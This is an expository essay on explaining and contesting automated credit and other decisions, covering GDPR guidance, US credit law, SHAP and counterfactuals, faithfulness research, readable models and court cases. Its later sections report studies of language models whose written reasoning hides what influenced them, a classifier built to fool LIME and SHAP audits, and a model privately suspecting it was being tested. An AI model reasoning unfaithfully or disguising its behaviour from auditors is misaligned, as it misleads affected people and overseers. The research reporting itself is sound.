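The Dutch data protection authority has gone further than the CJEU on what can be explained. In April 2026 it published draft guidance on automated decisions under the GDPR. Organisations would have to give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a personal one on request. The personal explanation would set out the data that affected the decision, the weight given to each factor, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026).

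PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the authority ranks models by how easily people can explain them. Small decision trees and simple formulas are among the easiest. In the authority's example, a model estimates the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre, so anyone can see that an extra square metre always adds €5,000. Larger models, including some neural networks, need additional techniques, such as calculating how much each factor contributed or showing what would have changed the result. The authority warns that these techniques may not explain enough by themselves, and cites a study that found none of them yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected.

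Opaque models are the hardest case, because the authority doubts that any current technique can explain them sufficiently. Before using such a model, an organisation would have to work out whether it could meet its duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque models for these decisions are unlikely to comply with the GDPR.

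The authority also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model why it decided as it did. If someone asks for the square root of 9, the model may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model arrived at it. A bank that asked a language model to justify a refusal might receive a sensible paragraph about missed payments, whether or not they had affected the result.

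This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's remark about variations. The bank can change one fact, rerun a model that nobody can trace, and truthfully report the result. If that is always enough, almost any model is explainable in law, and paragraph 61 requires little. But if the Dutch authority is right, an organisation cannot lawfully use an opaque model for fully automated decisions with serious effects. I would not read the Court as approving variations for every model, because it said only that a national court could accept them for the profiling in CK's case, and it still required an account of the principles actually applied. A court that took the duty to explain seriously might well want more than variations.

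The draft gives more practical advice on wording. The authority cites "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as an example of how not to explain a refused loan, and would prefer a plain statement that the amount requested mattered most. As an example of what a good explanation can uncover, it describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan, and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

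Hogan Lovells encouraged companies to use the consultation, which closed on 26 May, to ask whether the requirements were feasible for complex or proprietary models. Companies could object that the draft could turn a duty of transparency into a ban on the most accurate models. The authority could answer that the ban would cover only fully automated decisions. It planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme for the authority's workshop at the data protection conference. By early December, the guidance was apparently still a draft.

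The authority is already enforcing the duty to inform people. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber, which had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the authority objected to the lack of meaningful human involvement and to how little Uber had told the drivers. Uber has appealed. In October the authority published an investigation of 29 debt collection agencies, some of which used AI and social media to estimate whether people would pay. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the authority wants the agencies to explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms.

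### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law entitles a person who is refused credit to the reasons, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, known as Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must issue an "adverse-action notice" that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

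The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered, much as the CJEU later required an explanation of the principles actually applied. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

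Even with a scorecard, the reasons a lender gives can depend on how it chooses them. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 5 for years in the same job. The commentary allows the lender to compare these scores with the averages for applicants who only just passed, say 35 and 15. Payment history is then the bigger problem, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10. The lender may instead use the averages for all applicants, say 30 and 18, which makes years in the job the bigger problem, with a shortfall of 13 points against 10. With a dozen factors, these two lawful methods could produce different lists of four reasons.

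In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex or opaque for it to identify the reasons for its decision. The agency can withdraw the circular, but its conclusion follows fairly directly from the regulation, which has no exception for complex models.

American applicants have another advantage if the lender relied on a credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, and entitles the applicant to a free copy and to dispute mistakes in it. For example, an applicant whose notice mentions a missed payment can order the report and, if the payment was someone else's, have the report corrected. The applicant can do this without anyone understanding the model, and without knowing about the right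 in advance. In the Netherlands, nearly two in five of 1,480 people surveyed did not know that they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, PPC Land reports.

California's privacy rules are closer to the European model. On request, a business must explain the purpose of the tool, its logic as applied to the person's data, and how the business used the output. Unlike the GDPR, the rules let the business leave out trade secrets without first giving them to a court or regulator. Colorado's draft rules would require reasons after a human review, which might be more helpful to someone disputing a missed payment because the reasons would have to address that person's own evidence.

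| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions with serious effects | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit, whoever decides | Significant decisions in which a tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, sometimes a credit agency | The operator | The lender | The business using the tool |
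| Must the person ask? | Yes, for a personal explanation | Yes | No, unless the lender only gives notice of the right to ask | Yes |
| What they learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons | The purpose, the logic and how the business used the output |

### When the operator has no adequate explanation

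A European bank that cannot explain its model's refusals has to change how it makes them. It could switch to a model it can explain, or it could let the current model approve applicants automatically and send the rest to its officers, who would decide for themselves and write down their own reasons. If the model sends 3,000 of 10,000 daily applicants to officers, and each officer can read 48 files a day, the bank would need 63 officers, rather than the more than 200 it would need to read every file.

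The second arrangement works only if the officers have their own reasons for the decision. If the only reason they can give is that the model estimated the risk at 11 per cent, the decision is probably still automated, and the bank still has to explain the estimate. If they rely on their own judgement, they may make more mistakes than the model. Some applicants would then be refused for a reason they can understand when the model would have approved them.

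An American lender owes an applicant specific reasons for refusing credit whether a model or an officer makes the decision, so bringing in an officer does not remove this duty. If the officer refused because of the model's estimate, the lender has to identify the factors that produced the estimate. If nobody can do that accurately, the lender should not use the model to refuse credit.

In both places, the bank can best find this out before it buys the model. It can ask the provider to explain a few hundred old refusals, and have its own staff check whether changing the facts named in each explanation changes the result. It can also require the provider by contract to keep supplying such explanations, since retraining the model may make earlier ones wrong. A bank that skips these steps and sends out inadequate explanations risks an order or a fine, but CK's case suggests that the applicant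 may still wait a long time for a better explanation.

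## Can an opaque decision be explained truthfully?

A bank may owe an applicant an explanation that its model doesn't supply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that combines several hundred decision trees, so no single rule accounts for a refusal. The bank can estimate how much each fact about the applicant mattered, or find a change that would have reversed the decision. It could also have chosen a model simple enough to understand. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice was more open to explanations produced after the decision than the Dutch authority is in its draft guidance. Both views are defensible, because an explanation can be true and still leave out what the applicant needs to know.

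### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose the bank lends only to people with an income of at least €30,000 and debt of at most €10,000. It refuses an applicant with an income of €25,000 and debt of €15,000.

If the model is simple enough to read, as scorecards and short decision trees are, the bank can give the applicant this rule. The applicant can check both figures, see how far short they fall, and work out that paying off the debt alone won't help. They can also object to the rule, perhaps because an income of 25 goes further for someone who pays no rent.

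If the model is too complex to read, the bank can calculate a weight for each fact. A popular method called SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The bank picks a reference applicant whom the model approves, say with an income of 40 and a debt of 5. It replaces the reference applicant's facts with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how the result changes at each step. Because the order can matter, the weight of a fact is its average effect over all possible orders:

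φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the weight of fact i, and n is the number of facts. S is a set of facts that does not include i, |S| is the number of facts in it, and the sum covers every such set. The model's result is v(S) when the facts in S come from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S go in before i. (An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 6.)

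If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the reference applicant scores 1. Replacing that applicant's income with the refused applicant's lowers the score to 0, and then replacing the debt changes nothing, so income has an effect of −1 and debt has an effect of 0. If the debt is replaced first, debt has an effect of −1 and income has an effect of 0. Each averages −½ across the two orders, so each gets half the blame for the refusal.

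The bank would still refuse the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15, so correcting only one of them wouldn't help, although the applicant might conclude that it would. The weights would be the same if the bank accepted anyone who met *either* condition. Under that rule, whichever fact went in first would have no effect and the other would cause the refusal, so the average would again be −½ each. But an income of 30 would then be enough, even with a debt of 15. The weights are correct, but the applicant can't tell from them whether to fix one problem or both.

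The nearest counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan with an income of 30 and a debt of 10. From this, the applicant learns that both must change and by how much.

| Explanation | What the applicant receives | What they can do with it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Income of at least 30 and debt of at most 10 | Check the facts, plan, and object to the limits | Why the bank chose those limits |
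| Shapley weights | Income and debt each account for half the refusal | Check the two facts that mattered | Whether fixing one is enough, and how far to go |
| Counterfactual | Approval at an income of 30 and a debt of 10 | Check the facts and aim for a target | Whether other changes would also work |

Real models are harder to explain because they use more facts. Twelve facts can be arranged in 479,001,600 orders and form 4,096 combinations. SHAP has an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees, but SHAP takes a lot of computation for other kinds, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

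Counterfactuals can also go out of date. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that an applicant who spends two years following the bank's advice will be two years older, and the advice may no longer hold at that age. The bank may also have retrained its model by then. It could deal with both problems by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

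An applicant who thinks the income limit is unfair gains little from even reliable advice on how to meet it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that research on this kind of advice assumes a cooperative setting, in which the person sees nothing wrong with the model's decision.

### When methods disagree

LIME, an alternative to SHAP, makes many small changes to an applicant's data and fits a simple model to the results. Other methods measure how much the output changes when each fact is changed slightly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations. One described a bankruptcy that counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

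The team then compared six methods on models trained with four datasets. One was the COMPAS data on American defendants, which has only seven facts per person. For a neural network trained on that data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German loan applications with 20 facts each. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs, so the problem varies with the data. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would resolve a disagreement, in 86 per cent of responses they either gave an arbitrary preference, such as a favourite method, or did not know.

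Explanations can differ even when the bank always uses the same method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models of different types can make the same predictions but give the facts different weights. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) found that the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason in more complex credit models, as it did in the American scorecard example.

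Explanations can differ and still all be true. In the loan example, a method that measures tiny changes would give income and debt a weight of zero, because a tiny change in either, such as an income of 25.1, would not change the decision. Shapley values give each of them half. Both results are correct, since the first describes the effect of small changes to the applicant's figures and the second describes what separates the applicant from someone the bank accepted. The bank would mislead the applicant only if it reported the zeros as proof that income and debt didn't matter.

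Some methods are also imprecise. LIME changes the input at random, so its results can vary from one run to the next, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out.

### When the explainer has something to hide

A bank that wanted to discriminate could go further and design its model to deceive these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this with classifiers that decided purely by race or gender. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial variations on a person's data, which often look unlike any real person's, so the team trained a detector to recognise them. The disguised classifier used a harmless fact when the data looked artificial and race or gender when it looked real.

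On the German loan data, the disguise made LIME rank the harmless fact first for 91 per cent of applicants, although gender alone had decided every case. A separate disguise against SHAP removed gender from first place for 85 per cent. It also changed about a fifth of the decisions, while the one against LIME changed none, so it would be less useful to a lender that wanted to discriminate. A supervisor could probably catch either disguise by taking real applications and changing only the gender, since the detector would still treat those applications as real.

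Later work has improved detection of this deception but hasn't eliminated it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and found that a new measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. But the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that such deception remains possible even when outsiders can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model itself.

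*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes engineers looking for a model's faults from a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the people used for comparison and, to some extent, the shape of the model. When Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain the same prediction by the same model, the explanations differed sharply. A bank could run all four and send the applicant whichever was hardest to dispute. Nobody could prove that choice wrong, because there is no uniquely correct way to assign weights to the factors behind a complicated model's prediction.

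The bank has similar freedom when choosing a counterfactual explanation. If several counterfactuals are true, it can often choose one that avoids a sensitive fact, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers decision-makers that gain by withholding counterfactuals altogether.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations are pointless or even harmful when the two sides have opposing interests. They want outsiders to test the decisions directly, and they see a ban on opaque models as the only option for anyone who wants to leave the operator no discretion. Their conclusion about explanations goes too far. If the bank truthfully reports that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, an applicant who never missed one can use that to contest the decision, whatever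 the bank's motives. A regulator could also remove much of the bank's discretion by fixing the method and the comparison group, and by requiring the bank to list every fact that, if corrected on its own, would have reversed the decision. The prescribed method would still be one of several reasonable ones, but the bank could no longer pick a different one for each awkward case.

### Plausible and faithful reasoning

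A language model can usually write a fluent explanation of its own answer. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test for faithfulness through the model's behaviour, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains. One test is to add something to the input that changes the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

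*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends a well-known experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), who inserted hints at an answer into multiple-choice questions. The six types of hint included an opinion from the user, a visual pattern and a clue in the question's metadata. Chen and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint influenced the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more honest.

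Young gave 498 such questions to 12 openly available models. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a bank that sent applicants only the final answer would leave out much of what the model had disclosed.

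*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found it in a lending test, in which seven language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Software generated a list of facts that might influence the models and wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one of those facts. The team counted an influence as hidden if the models' reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed between the two versions.

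Five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, which raised their approval rates by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions. In one example, two applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable to an applicant who hadn't seen the other.

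These effects are small, the applications weren't real, and the models were no longer the newest by late 2026. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that other differences between the two versions might affect the apparent direction of a bias. Still, a difference of 3.7 percentage points would change the number of approvals by 370 across 10,000 applications, and someone reading the explanations one at a time probably wouldn't notice.

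Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking a different question. They argue that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different person, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

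(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent removes 6 of every 20 errors and scores 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

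However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

A bank might learn from its model's explanations that income and missed payments usually matter most, and still miss a small effect of religion. Those explanations would help an applicant who plans to reapply, but not a regulator looking for discrimination. The bank also can't easily choose a model for the faithfulness of its explanations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measured faithfulness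 in different ways.

### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also examine a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring decisions. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models' interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between races or sexes, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. Karvonen and Marks then found the activation patterns that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them, which reduced the differences to typically below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent.

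This is better evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the decisions changed with it. The change also corrected the problem without anyone having to understand the whole model, but the researchers had to know which characteristics to look for.

A newer technique might reveal causes that nobody suspected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In one test, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with these descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them. In another test, of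 whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down.

The descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic says that they sometimes include details that are not in the text the model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, blame the scoring method, arguing that a description scores well if the second copy can identify the original activation from it, whether or not the description is true. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a related technique picked out the right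 activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but the researcher who obtained that result did not take it as evidence that the descriptions were good.

Šekrst and Geld prefer explanations that researchers can test separately. In an earlier study, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had misidentified the feature, the test could have exposed the mistake. But such tests take a lot of work for each question, and Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will instead treat the English descriptions as testimony, or take a description that shows nothing wrong as proof that nothing was wrong.

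A lender could use the descriptions more cautiously. If one mentioned an applicant's religion, the lender could change the religion on a few thousand applications and see whether the decisions changed. The lender would need access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents a model from a provider may not have.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice, and that designers should instead build models people can read from the start. An explanation produced afterwards may not match what the model did, whereas people can see how a scorecard reaches its result by reading the scorecard itself. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and complains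 that most people never try to build a readable one.

The main objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes, though how many more depends on the data. For ordinary credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that studies over the past decade consistently rank combinations of decision trees above logistic regression, the method behind conventional scorecards. It describes the margin as "material but not overwhelming".

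*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and opaque models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.05 of the best opaque model on five datasets, and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. A neural network designed to be readable came within about 0.02 of the best opaque model on six of the seven, though a refused applicant might not find it readable.

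Other comparisons also find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 drug research tasks, in which readable models were slightly less accurate, and a study of public policy decisions, which found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train.

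This evidence comes mainly from data that fit into a table, like income, debt and years in a job. A scorecard can't use a chest scan or a ten-page letter from a benefits claimant until someone has turned it into a list of facts. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones, but the results on credit data do little to support that. For decisions based on images or long texts, a rule that allowed only readable models could lead to many more wrong decisions.

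A comparison of opaque and readable loan models should also count the mistakes that people later correct. Suppose a bank's opaque model makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and a readable one makes 300. If applicants and loan officers corrected 100 more errors because they could read the second model, both models would leave the same number uncorrected. The benchmarks don't measure these corrections. Readability may not help people make them, since Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly readable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes. But those people were checking a model's predictions, whereas applicants would be checking facts about themselves.

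Lawmakers could adopt part of Rudin's proposal without banning opaque models. They could require a lender that wants to use an opaque model to first build the best readable model it can, test both on the same past loans, and publish the difference in results. The lender would have a strong case for using the opaque model if it avoided one bad decision in ten, but would have trouble justifying refusals it can't fully explain if the model avoided only one in a thousand.

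## On what grounds can a person contest a decision that nobody can follow?

An applicant can successfully challenge a refusal by showing that the bank used false information, broke the law or ignored something relevant, without having to show how its model arrived at 11 per cent. But the bank has most of the evidence, so a challenge often depends on what the applicant can make it hand over, and on who has the burden of proof when the evidence doesn't settle a point.

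### Six grounds for a refused applicant

The simplest ground is wrong data. The applicant needs the credit file, which the bank and the credit agency hold, and something that contradicts it, such as bank statements showing no missed payments. They must also show that the mistake affected the decision, which only the bank or the provider can establish, by running the model again on the corrected file. If the estimate falls from 11 to 7 per cent, below the 8 per cent cut-off, the applicant wins without anyone having to explain either figure.

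The model may also use a factor that the law forbids, such as sex or religion. The bank can test for direct use by changing that one fact and rerunning the application. If the model discriminates indirectly, for instance through postcodes, the evidence comes from comparing how the bank treated many applicants from different groups. An applicant knows only of their own refusal, so this kind of claim usually needs a regulator or a group. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission claim that its hiring software filtered out older applicants. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) points out that the agency could detect the pattern from the software's decisions alone.

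A model can predict well overall but badly for people like the applicant. If the applicant has just moved to the country, the relevant evidence is how many recent migrants were in the training data, and how the default rate among those who received loans compared with the model's predictions. The provider has the training data and the bank has the repayment records, but together they may have too few cases to settle the question.

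The applicant may instead know someone with the same income, debts and payment history who got a loan. A fixed scoring model gives identical files identical scores, so a different result suggests that the bank retrained the model between the two decisions, that an officer overrode one of them, or that the model used another fact. To find out which, the applicant needs other people's files, which the bank would have to anonymise. This ground is weak near the cut-off, because any cut-off separates people who are almost alike, such as an applicant refused at 8.1 per cent and another accepted at 7.9.

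A breach of procedure is often easier to prove. The bank may have given no reasons, missed a deadline or denied a human review that the law required. The applicant has the letters, and the bank's logs show whether an officer opened the file. *Contestability* (Bellovin) cites a 2017 Arkansas case in which a court struck down an algorithm for allocating home care because the state had not given proper notice, so the court did not need to examine how the algorithm worked. The remedy for a procedural breach may be only a new decision, which can be another refusal. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) argues that American insurance law should go further and treat a denial without meaningful human review or adequate explanation as an injury in itself, even if the insurer owed nothing.

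Finally, the applicant may have information that the model lacked, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. This time the applicant holds the evidence, but must persuade someone with authority that it is relevant. A benefits claimant can do this by citing the legal test for the benefit. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* warns that the factors in a government's system must not displace legal criteria such as medical necessity. A private bank has more freedom to choose its criteria, and could answer that it lends only on current income.

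An applicant can fail on all six grounds and still believe that 11 per cent is too high. If the bank used the one-page scorecard, the applicant could argue that it gives too much weight to years in the same job. They can't make that argument about a model whose weighting nobody can follow, and this is probably their main loss from opacity. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because courts seldom overturn a rule for weighing things badly, even when everyone can read it.

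### Getting hold of the evidence

Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Of the 120 with a result, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least partial evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none.

Stewart does not claim that access to evidence caused the difference, since people with strong cases are more likely to sue and to get that far. The way Stewart classified access also exaggerates the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with a good case would therefore tend to count as having evidence, whatever documents they had received. Evidence also did not help where the law did not recognise the complaint. In six cases against online platforms,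 the challengers had full access but lost because American law shields platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

Stewart proposes a right to test the system before any lawsuit. Without seeing the model's internals, the applicant would submit altered versions of their application and see whether the result changed. For high-risk uses, a licensed representative might do this on their behalf. The applicant would learn more than from a counterfactual explanation written by the bank, because they would choose the changes. They could remove the missed payment, change their sex or add the new salary, and these tests would cover three of the six grounds. They couldn't learn whether the model works for recent migrants or how the bank treated everyone else. The bank might object that people would use the tests to copy or game its model, but it could reduce that risk by limiting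 each applicant to, say, 20 tests.

### A secret score in Wisconsin and another in Houston

Two American courts reached different results when people challenged scores that they could not fully examine. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, partly because a tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information behind his sentence because the tool's weights are a trade secret.

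In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the judge's use of the score. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his number of previous arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. But the court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it cannot be the deciding factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry warnings, including that the score's weights are secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

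Loomis could therefore challenge wrong data, but had much less chance on other grounds. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, because the method was secret. Loomis lost on this point, partly because he had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The court also thought that using gender made the tool more accurate. A judge who is warned that a tool is unvalidated still doesn't know how far to discount its score.

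In Houston, the school district rated teachers partly by a statistic, produced by the software company SAS, that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It did not check the teachers' scores. The teachers could not check them either, and their expert failed to reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher. The district would not promptly correct a mistake it found in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

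In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that using SAS's secret algorithm to evaluate teachers violated their right to due process. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their samples. The controllers were entitled to have the samples tested independently, and a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy.

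The case never reached a final judgment. In October 2017 the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them, according to a union statement reproduced in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017). American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

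Differences in the facts help reconcile the two cases. Loomis could see the answers that went into his score, and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence. The Houston teachers could not see all the data behind their scores, and the judge in their case found it hard to believe that any hearing officer would feel free to disregard a low one. But that judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The judge considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data, whether or not it measured good teaching. A district could therefore meet this standard with a poor measure, as long as teachers could recalculate their scores. Both cases concern constitutional limits on government, so an applicant refused by a private bank could not rely on either.

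### Detailed procedures or an open right

Legislators who want people to be able to challenge private decisions have to design a process. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify the options by two choices. Legislators can spell out the details in advance, such as deadlines and forms, or just state that a right exists and leave the details to others. They can also provide only a procedure, or add substantive grounds on which a person is entitled to win. A right to contest a loan refusal could take any of these forms:

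| | Detailed rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | The applicant has 30 days to object, and the bank has 14 days to reply | The applicant may contest the refusal |
| Procedure and grounds | The bank must also rerun the model if the applicant proves an error in the file | The bank must also reverse a refusal that was unfair |

The GDPR mostly takes the form in the top right, because it does not specify how people can contest a decision. This lets a bank adapt the process to unusual cases, but it also lets the bank read an applicant's letter and refuse again. If the law set a deadline and listed the grounds for a challenge, the applicant could tell when the bank had broken the rules. But nobody can list in advance every fact that a model might have missed. A sensible law might therefore have detailed rules for errors in the data, which are common and easy to describe, and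 an open standard for new facts.

Kaminski and Urban observe that American proposals mostly favour system-wide regulation, and they want an individual right as well. The six grounds suggest why people need both. An applicant can argue alone about wrong data, a missed deadline or a new job, but needs information about other people to show that the model is unreliable for recent migrants or treats similar people differently. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right might let an association of migrants challenge the bank's testing without waiting for a member with a perfect case.

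### Who must prove what

The person who sues normally has to prove their case, and this matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose 40 recent migrants received loans from the bank, and two defaulted. That is 5 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 17 per cent. That range is too wide for the applicant to prove that the model overestimates the risk for migrants, or for the bank to prove that the model's estimates for them are sound, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

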